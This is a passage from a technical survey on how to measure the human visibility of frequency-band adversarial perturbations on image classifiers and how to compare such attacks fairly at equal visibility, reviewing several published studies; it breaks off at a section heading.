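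A perturbation can match an image's spectrum and still be visible. An ordinary cosine similarity ignores size, so making a perturbation ten times stronger would not change its score. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a perturbation with a matching spectrum will be mostly smooth. Masking might hide it where the picture has texture of similar frequency, but a spectrum of the whole image doesn't record where that texture is. In a photograph of grass under a clear sky, noise with a matching spectrum could disappear in the grass and stand out in the sky. Frequency Cosine Similarity is better suited to testing whether noise looks natural, or would pass a filter for unusual spectra, than to testing whether people can see it.

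### A rule and a check

For perturbations confined to a frequency band, the best default is a norm weighted by contrast sensitivity. It has had little direct testing on adversarial images, but its thresholds come from experiments that varied frequency. If the viewing distance is unknown, researchers can compute the norm with the flat threshold curve at the nearest and furthest plausible distances and keep the higher value.

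AlexNet LPIPS, averaged over many images, is a sensible addition when the perturbations differ in kind, such as recolouring and spatial warps. Every report should include L2 and L-infinity norms so that others can reproduce the attack. Comparisons between low and high frequencies should not rely on SSIM or NDV. An attack should not be evaluated with a measure that it used as a target or a limit.

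The first check on any measure for band-limited perturbations should be its sensitivity curve, which can be found without volunteers. The curve shows how strong ripples of several frequencies must be to reach the same score when added to flat grey and to a few photographs. Those strengths can then be compared with human thresholds at the relevant viewing distances, a test that SSIM fails.

If the curve looks plausible, the next step is to test the measure on people. The test uses noise in a low, a middle and a high frequency band, scaled so that the measure gives all three the same score and people pick out the changed image about 75% of the time on average. If the measure is good, the three detection rates will be roughly equal. About 100 independent answers per band should be enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points, which is large enough to reject the measure for this purpose. If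 an attack optimised anything related to the measure, the test should use the attack's finished images instead of noise.

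## Setting limits on attacks that depend on frequency

A visibility measure gives every perturbation a score. To turn it into a threat model, we add a limit and assume that the attacker can make any change that scores at or below it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) expresses this condition as d(x, δ) ≤ ε, where x is the image, δ is the perturbation, d is the measure and ε is the limit. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it still labels correctly after the most damaging change allowed.

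The attacker searches all the allowed perturbations for the most damaging one, so the strongest attack will tend to rely on any frequency whose visibility the measure underestimates.

### Caps, ellipsoids and LPIPS balls

Let V₁, V₂ and so on be the DCT coefficients of a perturbation, and let Tₖ be the visibility threshold of coefficient k. A visibility limit can then take any of these forms:

- Cap on each coefficient: |Vₖ| ≤ λTₖ for every k. With λ = 1, each coefficient can reach its own just-noticeable level.
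- Weighted L2 limit: Σ(wₖVₖ)² ≤ ε², where the visibility weight wₖ is 1/Tₖ. The allowed set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions that people see least well.
- LPIPS ball: ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε, where φ collects the scaled features of a neural network.

Capping each coefficient separately does not account for how faint components add up. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients, and an attacker can push all of them to their thresholds at once. If we combine them with an exponent of 4, the total is 15 times the just-noticeable level, and with an exponent of 2 it is 224 times. A perturbation can therefore satisfy every cap and still be obvious. A weighted L2 limit restricts the combined change, so a larger change to one coefficient leaves less room for changes to the others.

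For small changes, the LPIPS ball is also approximately an ellipsoid, given by ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where J converts pixel changes into feature changes. The weighted L2 limit gives each frequency a separate, fixed weight, whereas J can mix frequencies and changes from image to image. How much a ripple counts toward the LPIPS limit can therefore depend on the picture around it.

### The worst case within an ellipsoid

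Let gₖ be the rate at which the classifier's loss (its error score) rises as coefficient k increases. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about ΣgₖVₖ. We want the largest rise that the weighted L2 limit allows.

Substituting uₖ = wₖVₖ turns the limit into an ordinary L2 ball, Σuₖ² ≤ ε², and the rise into Σ(gₖ/wₖ)uₖ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when the list of uₖ is proportional to the list of gₖ/wₖ. Dividing by wₖ again to recover the coefficients gives

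Vₖ = ε × (gₖ/wₖ²) / √(Σ(gⱼ/wⱼ)²),

and the loss rises by ε√(Σ(gⱼ/wⱼ)²). The change in each coefficient is therefore proportional to the gradient divided by the square of the visibility weight. Doubling a frequency's visibility cuts its share of the best perturbation to a quarter in amplitude, relative to the other frequencies.

With the same substitution, an attacker can use any standard L2 attack to search over the uₖ, dividing them by the weights and applying the inverse DCT to get the pixel perturbation. Clipping pixels to the valid range can change the result slightly.

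Suppose there are just two bands, with gradients of 2 at low frequency and 1 at high frequency, and visibility weights of 4 and 1. If the L2 norm is limited to 1, a low-frequency perturbation can raise the loss by 2 and a high-frequency one by 1. If visibility is limited to 1 instead, the low-frequency perturbation can have an amplitude of only ¼, so it raises the loss by ½, which is less than the high-frequency one's increase of 1.

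| Limit | Low only | High only | Best mixture | Low-frequency share of the best mixture's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 80% |
| Visibility of 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.5% |

The middle three columns give the rise in loss. An attacker free to mix the bands would switch almost entirely from low to high frequencies when the limit changed, even though the classifier stayed the same.

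In general, the low band wins at equal visibility only if its advantage in gradient is greater than its disadvantage in visibility:

g_low/g_high > w_low/w_high.

We can calculate the right-hand side for the ripple at the edge of the n = 32 mask and the finest ripple on a 299-pixel image, using the threshold curves for the 88 cd/m² screen:

| Viewing distance | Deng and Karam's constants | Watson and colleagues' constants | Flat curve at low frequencies |
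|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 60 cm | 1.0 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 120 cm | 45 | 56 | 13 |

At a viewing distance of 120 cm, the low-frequency ripple is the better choice only if the classifier's gradient is at least 13 times larger at that frequency than at the high frequency. At 60 cm, the required ratio depends on the threshold curve. A ratio of 2 would be enough under one curve but not under the other two.

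Real bands contain many coefficients, so the exponent used to combine them also matters. If N coefficients have the same gradient g and weight w, the best perturbation raises the loss by ε√N × g/w when the exponent is 2, and by εN^(3/4) × g/w when it is 4. On a 299-pixel image, the coefficients outside the n = 32 mask outnumber those inside it by about 86 to 1. If all the gradients and weights were equal, a perturbation outside the mask could raise the loss about 9 times as much as one inside it with an exponent of 2, and about 28 times as much with an exponent of 4. A weighted L2 limit is easier to work with, but it probably underestimates how well an attacker can hide a perturbation by spreading it thinly.

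### What attackers gained from caps on coefficients

The simplest limit on a frequency band is to allow no changes in it. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) found that low-frequency changes were perceptible, which violated the study's requirement that perturbations be imperceptible. Banning those changes would meet the requirement only if the remaining changes at other frequencies were also too small to notice.

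Deng and Karam used caps based on visibility thresholds to make universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image. They computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 others. They divided the 64 coefficients in each 8 by 8 block into three bands. The low band was the ten coefficients whose two indices add up to 3 or less, the high band was the ten whose indices add up to 11 or more, and the middle band was the other 44.

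The baseline was an existing universal attack that could change each pixel value by at most 10 grey levels. The fooling rate in the table is the share of images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The second column gives the largest root-mean-square change each limit allows before clipping, calculated from the published caps.

| Limit | Largest possible root-mean-square change, grey levels | Fooling rate, VGG16 | Fooling rate, ResNet50 |
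|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels per pixel value (baseline) | 10 | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Caps, middle band | 13.7 | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Caps, middle and high bands | 22.5 | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| Caps, all bands | 23.5 | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The capped attacks fooled VGG16 and ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers, more often than the baseline did, but their limits also allowed much more energy. With all bands open, the caps permit 5.5 times the baseline's largest possible energy. The higher fooling rates therefore show that a limit based on visibility can allow larger perturbations, not that the attack used its L2 norm more efficiently. Allowing larger perturbations is an advantage only if people don't see them.

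Deng and Karam judged the visibility of the perturbations from example images. They described the perturbation in the middle and high bands as nearly imperceptible and the baseline as perceivable. The full-band perturbation looked about as visible as the baseline. They didn't test observers, so we can't tell how often people would notice any of these patterns.

The middle band alone also did much better than either the low or the high band. The low band may have done worse only because its caps permit a root-mean-square change of at most 6.7 levels. The high band's caps permit up to 17.9 levels, more than the middle band's, so a small allowance can't explain its result. The classifier was probably less sensitive to the finest patterns, or the optimiser failed to find effective ones.

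With a linearised loss, the best perturbation under caps sets every coefficient to its cap, with the sign of its gradient. In the full-band attack, many coefficients at (0, 0) and (0, 3) were at their caps, but the values moved towards zero at higher frequencies. Deng and Karam infer that the caps prevented stronger low-frequency attacks. The high-frequency values suggest that the linear approximation works less well there. A universal perturbation has to work on many images at once, and the sign of the gradient may vary more between images for high-frequency coefficients than for low-frequency ones.

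Including the low band didn't reliably help patterns fool other classifiers. Each pattern was made for one network and tested on five, including the original. For four of the five source networks, the average fooling rate was higher without the low band. The differences were small, between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

### Loosening one end of the spectrum

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, gave the low and high frequencies separate multipliers. The cap on coefficient k was its threshold times

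λₖ = λ_low × (1 − S) + λ_high × S, where S = 1/(1 + e^(−(f − 4))),

and f is the frequency in cycles per degree. S rises smoothly from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around 4 cycles per degree, so λ_low mainly governs slower patterns and λ_high finer ones.

For most of their datasets, they set λ_low to 0 and λ_high between 1.5 and 3. These settings suppress low-frequency patterns but don't remove them completely. With settings of 0 and 3, the average brightness of a block can change by 0.05 times its visibility threshold, and the pattern at (0, 1) by 0.38 times. The pattern at (0, 3) can reach 2.7 times its threshold, although the formula places it close to the eye's peak sensitivity. The settings therefore don't keep the remaining patterns below their visibility thresholds.

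The attack was tested against four texture classifiers on each of six datasets. It had the highest average fooling rate on four datasets, for example 85.6% against 80.9% for the best competing attack on a dataset of describable textures. On the other two, it trailed the best competing attack by 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. Suppressing low-frequency patterns so strongly therefore did little to reduce the fooling rate, at least when λ_high allowed larger changes elsewhere.

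In one test, Deng and Karam varied the two multipliers on a single classifier and a dataset of material photographs. Raising either one increased the fooling rate and made the perturbation more visible, but raising λ_high increased the fooling rate more and visibility less than raising λ_low did.

Only four of the 64 coefficients in a block lie below 4 cycles per degree, so λ_low mainly controls those four. If the thresholds were equally accurate at all frequencies, loosening the limits on four coefficients shouldn't be more noticeable than loosening them on the other 60. It was more noticeable, which suggests that the thresholds for low frequencies are too high. This agrees with the evidence that single-block thresholds underestimate the visibility of smooth patterns that fill an image. Colour may also have contributed, because the method applied the same luminance thresholds to red, green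 and blue.

Another test replaced the thresholds with a single constant for all frequencies, chosen to give a similar fooling rate. The version with thresholds looked less visible and scored better on a similarity index for textures. This is better evidence for frequency weighting than a comparison at unequal strengths, but the test again relied on example images and an index that can miss changes in colour. In one comparison, a rival attack scored best on the index despite obvious colour distortion.

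### Penalising low-frequency change

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, discourage low-frequency changes without setting a limit on them. Their attack, SSAH, makes the network's internal features for the perturbed image less like those for the original and more like those for the most dissimilar image in the same batch. It also adds a penalty,

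0.1 × ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₁,

where x′ is the perturbed image and A keeps only the low-frequency part of a Haar wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine components. In practice, A replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average. A fine pattern that cancels out within every block incurs no penalty.

A penalty doesn't define a threat model, because the attack can still make a large low-frequency change if this helps enough. We therefore can't use it to measure a classifier's robust accuracy, but it can show how much an attack depends on low frequencies. The table gives results for ResNet-20, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs. SSA is the same attack without the penalty, and C&W is an older attack that minimises the L2 norm. Because A keeps only the low-frequency part, we can estimate the energy share by squaring the ratio of the two norms.

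| Attack | Success | L2 norm | L2 norm of the low-frequency part | Approximate share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 100% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 8% |
| SSA | 99.96% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 6% |
| SSAH | 99.94% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1% |

The penalty removed most of the low-frequency change while barely reducing the attacks' success rate, and the total L2 norm also fell. Random pixel noise would put 25% of its energy into the 2 by 2 averages, whereas even the attacks without a penalty put little there. Low frequencies were not very useful against this classifier to begin with.

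How well the cut-off hides the perturbation also depends on how much the image is enlarged. Averaging 2 by 2 blocks separates frequencies at roughly 0.25 cycles per pixel. At 33 pixels per degree, this is about 8 cycles per degree, so the penalty covers the frequencies that people see best. But if someone views a CIFAR-10 photograph enlarged eight times, the cut-off drops to about 1 cycle per degree. The perturbation that SSAH produces then lies mostly between 1 and 2 cycles per degree along each axis, where people see patterns well.

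Luo and colleagues assessed imperceptibility with L2 and L-infinity norms, the low-frequency norm in the table, and FID, which compares two collections of images. On ImageNet, SSAH had an FID of 3.90, compared with 11.56 for an attack that limits colour differences. The low-frequency norm is close to SSAH's penalty, so a low value was expected. None of these metrics measures whether a person would notice the change in a particular image.

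### Training a classifier on an LPIPS ball

An LPIPS limit also needs a radius. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 0.006 for saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG, and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A limit of 0.07 would allow the average attack but exclude the average crop. The radius also depends on the version of LPIPS, so a number from one study can't simply be reused in another. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with their unweighted version.

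Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers to resist any change within a set LPIPS distance of the original image. At each step, their perceptual adversarial training searches for a nearby image that the classifier gets badly wrong, then adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. To save time, the search omits the final step of bringing the image back within the limit, so some training images lie outside it. One version computes the distance with the classifier being trained, and the other uses a fixed AlexNet.

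The tests used ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The attacks were of medium strength, at which people had said that 11% to 42% of the perturbed images looked different from the originals. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG coefficients | Spatial warps | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
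| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| LPIPS, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The last column gives the percentage of images on which the classifier resists all five attacks. LPIPS training with the classifier's own features used none of these attacks but reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. It lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 16.5 percentage points relative to ordinary training.

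Almost all of the gain from training with LPIPS instead of L2 comes from warps and recolouring. On the L2, L-infinity and JPEG attacks, the LPIPS-trained classifiers did about as well as the L2-trained one or slightly worse. These results support using LPIPS to cover different kinds of change, but they don't show that it weights low and high frequencies correctly, because none of the five attacks was used to compare frequency bands at a fixed norm. Recolouring probably tests low frequencies most directly, but it also changes colour in ways that an ordinary smooth perturbation may not.

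Training on the broad set of changes within the LPIPS ball helped the classifiers resist specific attacks, but the strongest LPIPS-limited attack still reduced the best of them to 2.4% accuracy.

### The objection to every norm ball

Muthukumar and colleagues argue that no norm ball can separate safe changes, which keep an image's true label, from unsafe ones, which alter it. In their example, a photograph of rose hips undergoes four changes, all with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turns the photograph into a picture of something else. Because the norms are equal, an L-infinity ball around the original photograph includes either all four changed images or none of them.

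Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards pictures from other categories. From the image x, they draw a direction u to each of a set of training images x̃ with different labels. The score is

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the perturbation along u. Moving all the way to x̃ gives a score of at least 2, and moving halfway gives at least 1. With 50 training images for each of 1,000 categories, every photograph has 49,950 such directions. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so it can be very strong and still score low.

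The score can differ between δ and −δ, and between images. A frequency-weighted budget with fixed weights misses both differences, because it is a weighted norm that gives δ and −δ the same value on every image. Adding masking makes the weights depend on the image, but opposite perturbations still get the same score.

The objection is weaker, however, against a limit on visibility. Noise with a norm of 240/255 may leave the correct label unchanged, but anyone can see it, so a budget meant to admit only invisible changes should exclude it. A budget that small should also exclude pictures of a different object. The objection does apply to anyone who uses a norm ball to represent all the changes that preserve an image's content, and raising the budget to admit more realistic attacks leads to the same problem.

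Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measures on 150 combinations of corruption and severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Every L-infinity limit that excluded the average unsafe change also excluded many common corruptions. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a neural measure fitted to human similarity judgements, separated unsafe changes from common corruptions better. Severe corruptions in the weather and digital groups, which include fog, brightness and contrast, still tended to score high on both measures.

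Projected displacement probably gives higher scores to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones, though nobody designed it to. The difference between two photographs has most of its energy at low frequencies, so the directions towards other images are mostly smooth. A fine ripple has only a small component along any of these directions. Uniform brightening leaves the content intact but may have a large component, because many photographs in other categories are brighter. The measure therefore depends on frequency for a reason unrelated to human vision, and a low score doesn't mean that a change is hard to see.

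The study also recalculated the robust accuracy of six hardened classifiers, which it tested with L-infinity attacks of up to 16/255. Adding a limit on projected displacement raised the best classifier's accuracy from 25% to 32% and another's from 4% to 17%. The attack first searched for the worst change under the L-infinity limit alone and then moved it inside the new limit. A search designed for both limits might find stronger attacks, so the new accuracies are probably too high.

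The effect of the new limit also depends on its size. The calculation applied the same number, 16/255 or about 0.06, to projected displacement. A limit of 1 would have almost no effect on such small perturbations. A change of 16 grey levels per value can reach a score of 1 only if a picture from another category differs from the original by 32 levels or less in root mean square, and two unrelated photographs are rarely that similar.

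### Which frequencies classifiers respond to

Human thresholds give only the right-hand side of the break-even condition. To find the left-hand side, we need to know how the classifier's gradient varies with frequency.

The C&W results give a rough estimate of the gradient at low and high frequencies for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, because the best small perturbation under a plain L2 limit is proportional to the gradient. The 2 by 2 averages account for a quarter of the coefficients but only about 8% of the perturbation's energy, so the gradient per coefficient is about half as large there as at higher frequencies. By this estimate, low-frequency perturbations are less effective even at equal L2 norm, and weighting by visibility increases their disadvantage unless the viewer is close enough to see the fine patterns more easily.

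That ratio doesn't apply to every classifier. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and tested which parts still caused errors. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the low and middle frequencies caused most of the errors. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-20 behaved differently. A possible explanation is that a transformer's attention layers progressively weaken high frequencies, as shown in earlier work cited by *Beyond Compression* (2026).

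*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* measured sensitivity on ImageNet by adding noise to one block-DCT frequency at a time, using the full pixel budget. Across 1,000 images, the loss tended to fall as frequency increased, with some oscillation, for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a hardened WideResNet-50. All three were much less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. This favours low-frequency attacks at equal norm, and it suggests that an attacker gains little from coloured blotches, which people can see even when the brightness stays the same.

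The study proposes using the clean image's spectrum as a guide to a classifier's sensitivity. For brightness, the two had a correlation of 0.81 for the vision transformer and 0.70 for the hardened network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The image's spectrum is therefore not a safe substitute for measuring the classifier's sensitivity directly.

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured models' contrast sensitivity much as one would measure a person's. They showed noise from a narrow frequency band to eight open models that accept both images and text, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They averaged over 25 wordings of the question and defined a model's threshold as the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time.

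No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. Two sizes of Qwen2.5VL had the lowest and highest correlations with the human curve, 0.31 and 0.86. The wording of the prompt also changed the answers, so part of each curve may reflect a model's tendency to answer "yes".

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then added noise to photographs from ten categories, with the same root-mean-square error in every frequency band. They plotted results for two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, and each lost the most accuracy at the frequencies to which it had been most sensitive in the first test. If this holds more widely, then among equally visible attacks, a low-frequency one is a poor choice against models that are less sensitive than people at low frequencies.

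Neither noise test measures the gradient. Random noise is as likely to move a coefficient in the harmful direction as in the helpful one, so for small noise the average effect of the gradient is zero. The remaining rise in loss comes from its curvature. An attacker chooses the harmful sign each time, so a band can be fairly resistant to random noise and still be useful for an attack.

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) divides a perturbation's energy into seven or nine frequency bands, weights each band's energy by how strongly a vision-language model attends to that band, and adds up the results. We could also score the same spectrum with squared human visibility weights, which gives the squared weighted norm. The ratio of the two scores would indicate how much the model responds for a given level of visibility. The method converts images to greyscale first, so it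 would miss changes in colour alone.

With access to the classifier, we can measure the gradient directly. One backward pass gives the loss gradient for every pixel, and the DCT of that gradient, scaled to preserve the L2 norm, gives the gradient for every coefficient. The root mean square of the coefficient gradients in each band, taken over a few hundred images, gives the value of g for that band in the break-even condition. Repeating the measurement along the path of an attack is useful because the gradient at the original image may differ from the gradient near the point where the label changes.

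## Comparing attacks at equal visibility

A classifier's gradient shows which frequencies an attacker should prefer. Researchers measure how well an attack works by running it and counting the wrong labels, nearly always at a fixed norm. For attacks restricted to low frequencies, this measurement can overstate how stealthy the attacks are, because people may notice some of the successful perturbations. It can also miss failures of the classifier, because a benchmark's standard attacks may not find every damaging change that people would overlook.

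A benchmark can miss a failure because its attacks search the perturbation budget poorly or because the perturbation that causes the failure lies outside the budget. A smooth perturbation that peaks at 8 grey levels lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, so a perfect search of the ball would find it or something more damaging. If a standard attack finds neither, its search is too weak, and adding a low-frequency attack to the benchmark would help. A gradual colour change of 30 levels lies outside the ball, so catching that failure requires a different budget.

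### Plotting success against visibility

To avoid overstating stealth, we can compare attacks at equal visibility:

1. Fix the classifier, the attacker's goal and the number of steps or queries. Use only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.
2. Run each attack at several budgets, such as L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Repeat the attack at each budget instead of rescaling one perturbation, because the best pattern can change with the budget.
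3. Save the attacked images as ordinary files and compute the visibility of each one with a frequency-weighted norm, at the nearest and furthest plausible viewing distances.
4. Show people a sample from every attack and budget in a forced-choice test, to check that the computed visibility ranks the attacks correctly.
5. Plot success against visibility, with one curve per attack and one plot per viewing distance.

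The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in success at the same visibility. The horizontal gap shows how much more visible one attack must be to match the other's success.

Testing each attack at a single budget isn't enough to measure either gap, and visibility can change quickly with the budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the L2 limit from 1,200 to 2,400, attack success rose from 59.0% to 88.5%, but the share of pairs that people called different rose from 12% to 51%.

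Averages can also mislead. An attack might fool the classifier mostly on the images where its perturbation is obvious, and its average visibility would not reveal this. It is safer to count an image only if the attack succeeds and stays within the visibility limit. For attacks that rely on queries, we can define

S(v, Q) is the share of images for which the attack finds, using at most Q queries, a version with visibility at most v that the model mislabels.

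The experimenter can save the least visible successful image after 250, 500, 1,000 and more queries, then calculate S for any limit. With 500 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same images usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than one would expect from the separate margins.

The plot should list the viewing conditions: pixels per degree, screen luminance, any enlargement, how long each image stayed on screen, and whether people could see the original. Without these, readers can't tell which viewers the result applies to.

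### Four bands at one norm

In 2019, Sharma and colleagues compared frequency bands at a fixed norm to find out whether low-frequency attacks work because they search fewer directions or because low frequencies are especially useful. They used the momentum iterative method, a gradient attack that had won the 2017 competition, and restricted it with four kinds of mask that each kept the same number of DCT coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle band, or a random selection of rows and columns.

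The experiments used four types of mask, with n = 256, 128, 64 and 32, on 1,000 images. The L-infinity limit was 16/255 when any wrong label counted as success and 32/255 when the attacker wanted a particular one. The low-frequency mask always did better than the other three types, so a smaller search space can't be the whole explanation. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, produced similar trends.

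The masks' names describe positions in the coefficient grid and don't match the eye's range. At n = 128, the middle mask keeps an L-shaped strip between about the 191st and 230th rows and columns. For patterns that vary in one direction, the strip covers roughly 10.5 to 12.7 cycles per degree at 33 pixels per degree. People see these frequencies less well than those in the upper part of the low-frequency mask.

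Low-frequency attacks did better than unrestricted ones only in some settings:

| Target | How the attacker made the perturbation | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | With full access to it | Worse |
| Undefended classifier | On other undefended classifiers | No better |
| Hardened classifier | With full access, any wrong label, 1 step | Better |
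| Hardened classifier | With full access, any wrong label, 10 steps | About equal |
| Hardened classifier | With full access, chosen label, 10 steps | Better |
| Hardened classifier behind an image filter | On the hardened classifier alone | Much better |
| Hardened classifiers, with and without filters | On other classifiers, any wrong label | Much better |
| Hardened classifiers, with and without filters | On other classifiers, chosen label | Both largely failed |

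The low-frequency attack outperformed the unrestricted attack on hardened classifiers because hardening had greatly weakened only the unrestricted one. The competition's winning defence passed each image through a trained noise remover before classifying it, but the remover gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

We can't tell from these results which attack is stronger at equal visibility. Sharma and colleagues judged perturbations with n of 128 or less to be perceptible at 16/255, and unrestricted ones to be imperceptible at both 16/255 and 32/255. If they were right, a fair comparison would give the unrestricted attack more than twice the L-infinity budget of the low-frequency one. That could shrink or remove the low-frequency attack's advantage on hardened classifiers, and it would widen the unrestricted attack's lead on undefended ones.

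But they judged by eye, and they seem to have underestimated how visible the unrestricted perturbations are. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 39% of pairs different at a limit of only 8 levels. The attacks and classifiers differed, but it is hard to believe that 32 levels would usually be invisible. The sample images are evidence that the two attacks differ in visibility at 16/255, but they don't measure how much.

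### Why small images gave the opposite result

On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Sharma and colleagues tested a hardened classifier using a ten-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the success rate for each mask and the highest frequency the mask allows along one axis.

| n | Share of coefficients kept | Cycles per image, up to about | Full access | Transfer from a hardened model | Transfer from an undefended model |
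|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (unrestricted) | 100% | 16 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 12 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 8 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 4 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The classifier mislabelled 12.9% of test images without any attack. If the success rates include those errors, as seems likely, then the perturbations from undefended models caused almost no new errors, and the attack with n = 4 added about 14 percentage points of error, compared with 42 for the unrestricted attack.

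Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has only 32 by 32 coefficients per colour, the same number as their narrowest ImageNet mask, and both reach 16 cycles per image. An unrestricted attack on CIFAR-10 therefore covers the same frequency range, relative to the objects in the picture, as a strongly low-frequency attack on ImageNet. At n = 4, the attack is limited to two cycles per image, which is too coarse to alter most parts of an object.

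Another experiment supports this explanation and shows that attacks limited to very low frequencies are weak on large images too. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with F-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that targets a chosen frequency band. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 73% to 65.5% when the attack was limited to frequencies up to 2 cycles per image, and to 17.5% when it could use frequencies up to 15 cycles.

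In that study, perturbations in equally wide bands above 15 cycles per image reduced accuracy more than those in the lowest band, to between 3.0% and 6.8%. A band of fixed width contains many more coefficients at higher frequencies, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the ranking that Sharma and colleagues found. The band from 75 to 90 cycles has 11 times the area of the band from 0 to 15. Low-frequency perturbations can look strong or weak depending on whether the experimenter equalises the width of the bands or the number of coefficients, and neither choice equalises visibility.

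The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests differed in classifiers, training methods and budgets as well as image size. Still, a result on 32-pixel images is poor evidence about low-frequency attacks on ordinary-sized photographs.

### Success rates at similar perceptibility

Laidlaw and colleagues measured both the success and the visibility of attacks at three strengths. At the medium strength, L-infinity attacks succeeded on 44.3% of images, and people said 11% of the attacked images looked different from the originals. For L2 attacks, the figures were 59.0% and 12%. Since the visibility is nearly equal, the L2 attack appears stronger.

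However, each attack faced a classifier hardened against that same attack. A high success rate may mean that the attack is strong or that hardening against it worked badly. The rates also include images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. We can subtract those using the accuracies that the study reports without an attack:

| Medium-strength attack | Pairs called different | Images mislabelled under attack | Mislabelled without an attack | Added by the attack |
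|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 11% | 44.3% | 18.3% | 26.0 points |
| L2 | 12% | 59.0% | 24.7% | 34.3 points |
| JPEG coefficients | 16% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 10.0 points |

Subtracting the existing errors cuts the L2 attack's lead over L-infinity from 15 points to 8. The JPEG attack, which changes the DCT coefficients of small blocks, looks much weaker than either. At the highest strength, people called 51% of pairs different for both the L2 and JPEG attacks, but the L2 attack succeeded 88.5% of the time and the JPEG attack 44.0%.

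Which attack lowered accuracy more depended on how the classifier had been hardened. When it was hardened on L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 10.8% under the medium JPEG attack and 55.7% under the L-infinity attack. When it was hardened on JPEG attacks, accuracy was 74.8% under the medium JPEG attack and 13.7% under the L-infinity attack.

On ImageNet-100, the medium L2 attack did the most damage of the three on every hardened classifier, so its lead there is more convincing. L2 attacks did not lead on all of the study's CIFAR-10 classifiers. The one hardened on L2 attacks kept 47.8% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 39.5% under L-infinity attacks. Those tests used different budgets, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured perceptibility only on ImageNet-100, so the CIFAR-10 results don't compare the attacks at equal visibility. The ImageNet-100 comparison is also imperfect, because people in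 the study saw images made against the matching classifier, and an attack may produce more or less visible patterns against a different one. Running all the attacks on one classifier and showing people those images would fix this.

The study also can't show how low-frequency attacks compare with others, because it confined none of its attacks to a band of low frequencies.

### Whether the query savings survive

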